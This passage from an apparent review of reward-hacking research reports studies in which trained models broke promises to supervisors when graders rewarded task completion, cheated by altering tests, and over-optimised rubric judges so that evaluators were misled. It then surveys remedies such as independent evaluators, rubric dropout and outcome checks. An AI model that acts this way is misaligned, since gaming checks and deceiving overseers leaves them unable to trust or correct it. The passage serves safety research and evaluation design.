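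The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

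The difference between the two rows grew from 16 points to 78. A team that saw only the second row, where both versions had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, would wrongly conclude that the late version was more honest. An acceptance judgement can go wrong in the same way if the model behaves well only because it expects good behaviour to earn approval.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained with rewards for passing tests. That model had learned to cheat by changing the tests. Its average grader gap on one coding choice was 86 points, compared with 33 before that training.

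The o3 versions had no safety training, so the study doesn't show how often the o3 that OpenAI released would have broken its promises. The evidence comes from one training run of a now-old model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on fictional documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for. The grader was automatic, so the experiment did not measure how models respond to human approval, which could create a similar incentive.

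### Evaluators kept out of training

Developers can check a model with evaluators whose judgments are not used in the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to grade each answer against written criteria. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

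Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell to about 28%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Strictness alone would explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they started to fall. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so the team used it only for occasional checks.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three strong judges, none involved in training, to check criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With a weak training judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

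Even with the stronger training judge, the criteria remained a problem. Judges who applied the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the untrained one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The outside evaluators need to judge the answers on a different basis, because another judge with the same criteria can miss the same faults.

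The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were misled even though their verdicts had never been part of the reward, because the programming reward imitated the way such evaluators check code. An outside evaluator can also lose her independence gradually. If a team trains 20 versions and releases the one she rates highest, it is partly selecting for a version that benefits from her mistakes.

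Varying the criteria offers some protection. When Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of them at each training step, the model got worse more slowly, but the stronger judge's score on science questions still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without this change.

### More time, better evidence and known outcomes

There is little evidence that giving evaluators more time would help. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits. The reading questions were answerable, since people with no time limit had established the right answers, but those people never had to judge the trained model's arguments.

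A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from giving evaluators the source documents and a good set of tests than from doubling the time they have. In the experiment by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose well above chance only when the model and its judge had the full passages. In the programming task, the full set of tests caught errors that a student's three to five tests missed.

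The most direct remedy is to check whether the output was right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of imitated approval, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Checking every output is usually too expensive, but Moya and colleagues found that checking some of the accepted ones can be enough. They tested this on a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell. After they used the results of the checks to correct its training, its correctness began to rise.

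Such checks can also reveal a problem that doesn't show in the acceptance rate. In the memo example, a team that audited 20 accepted memos would expect to find about three wrong ones before training and, in the worst case, ten afterwards.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes asking users for feedback after they have seen a simulated outcome, such as whether a product they bought has the features they wanted. A user who learned that her booking did not exist would no longer reward the assistant for confirming it. Real outcomes can take much longer. The client with the loan may not know for years whether refinancing was a good choice, so the team would still need someone to check the memo's figures against the loan documents before rewarding the model.
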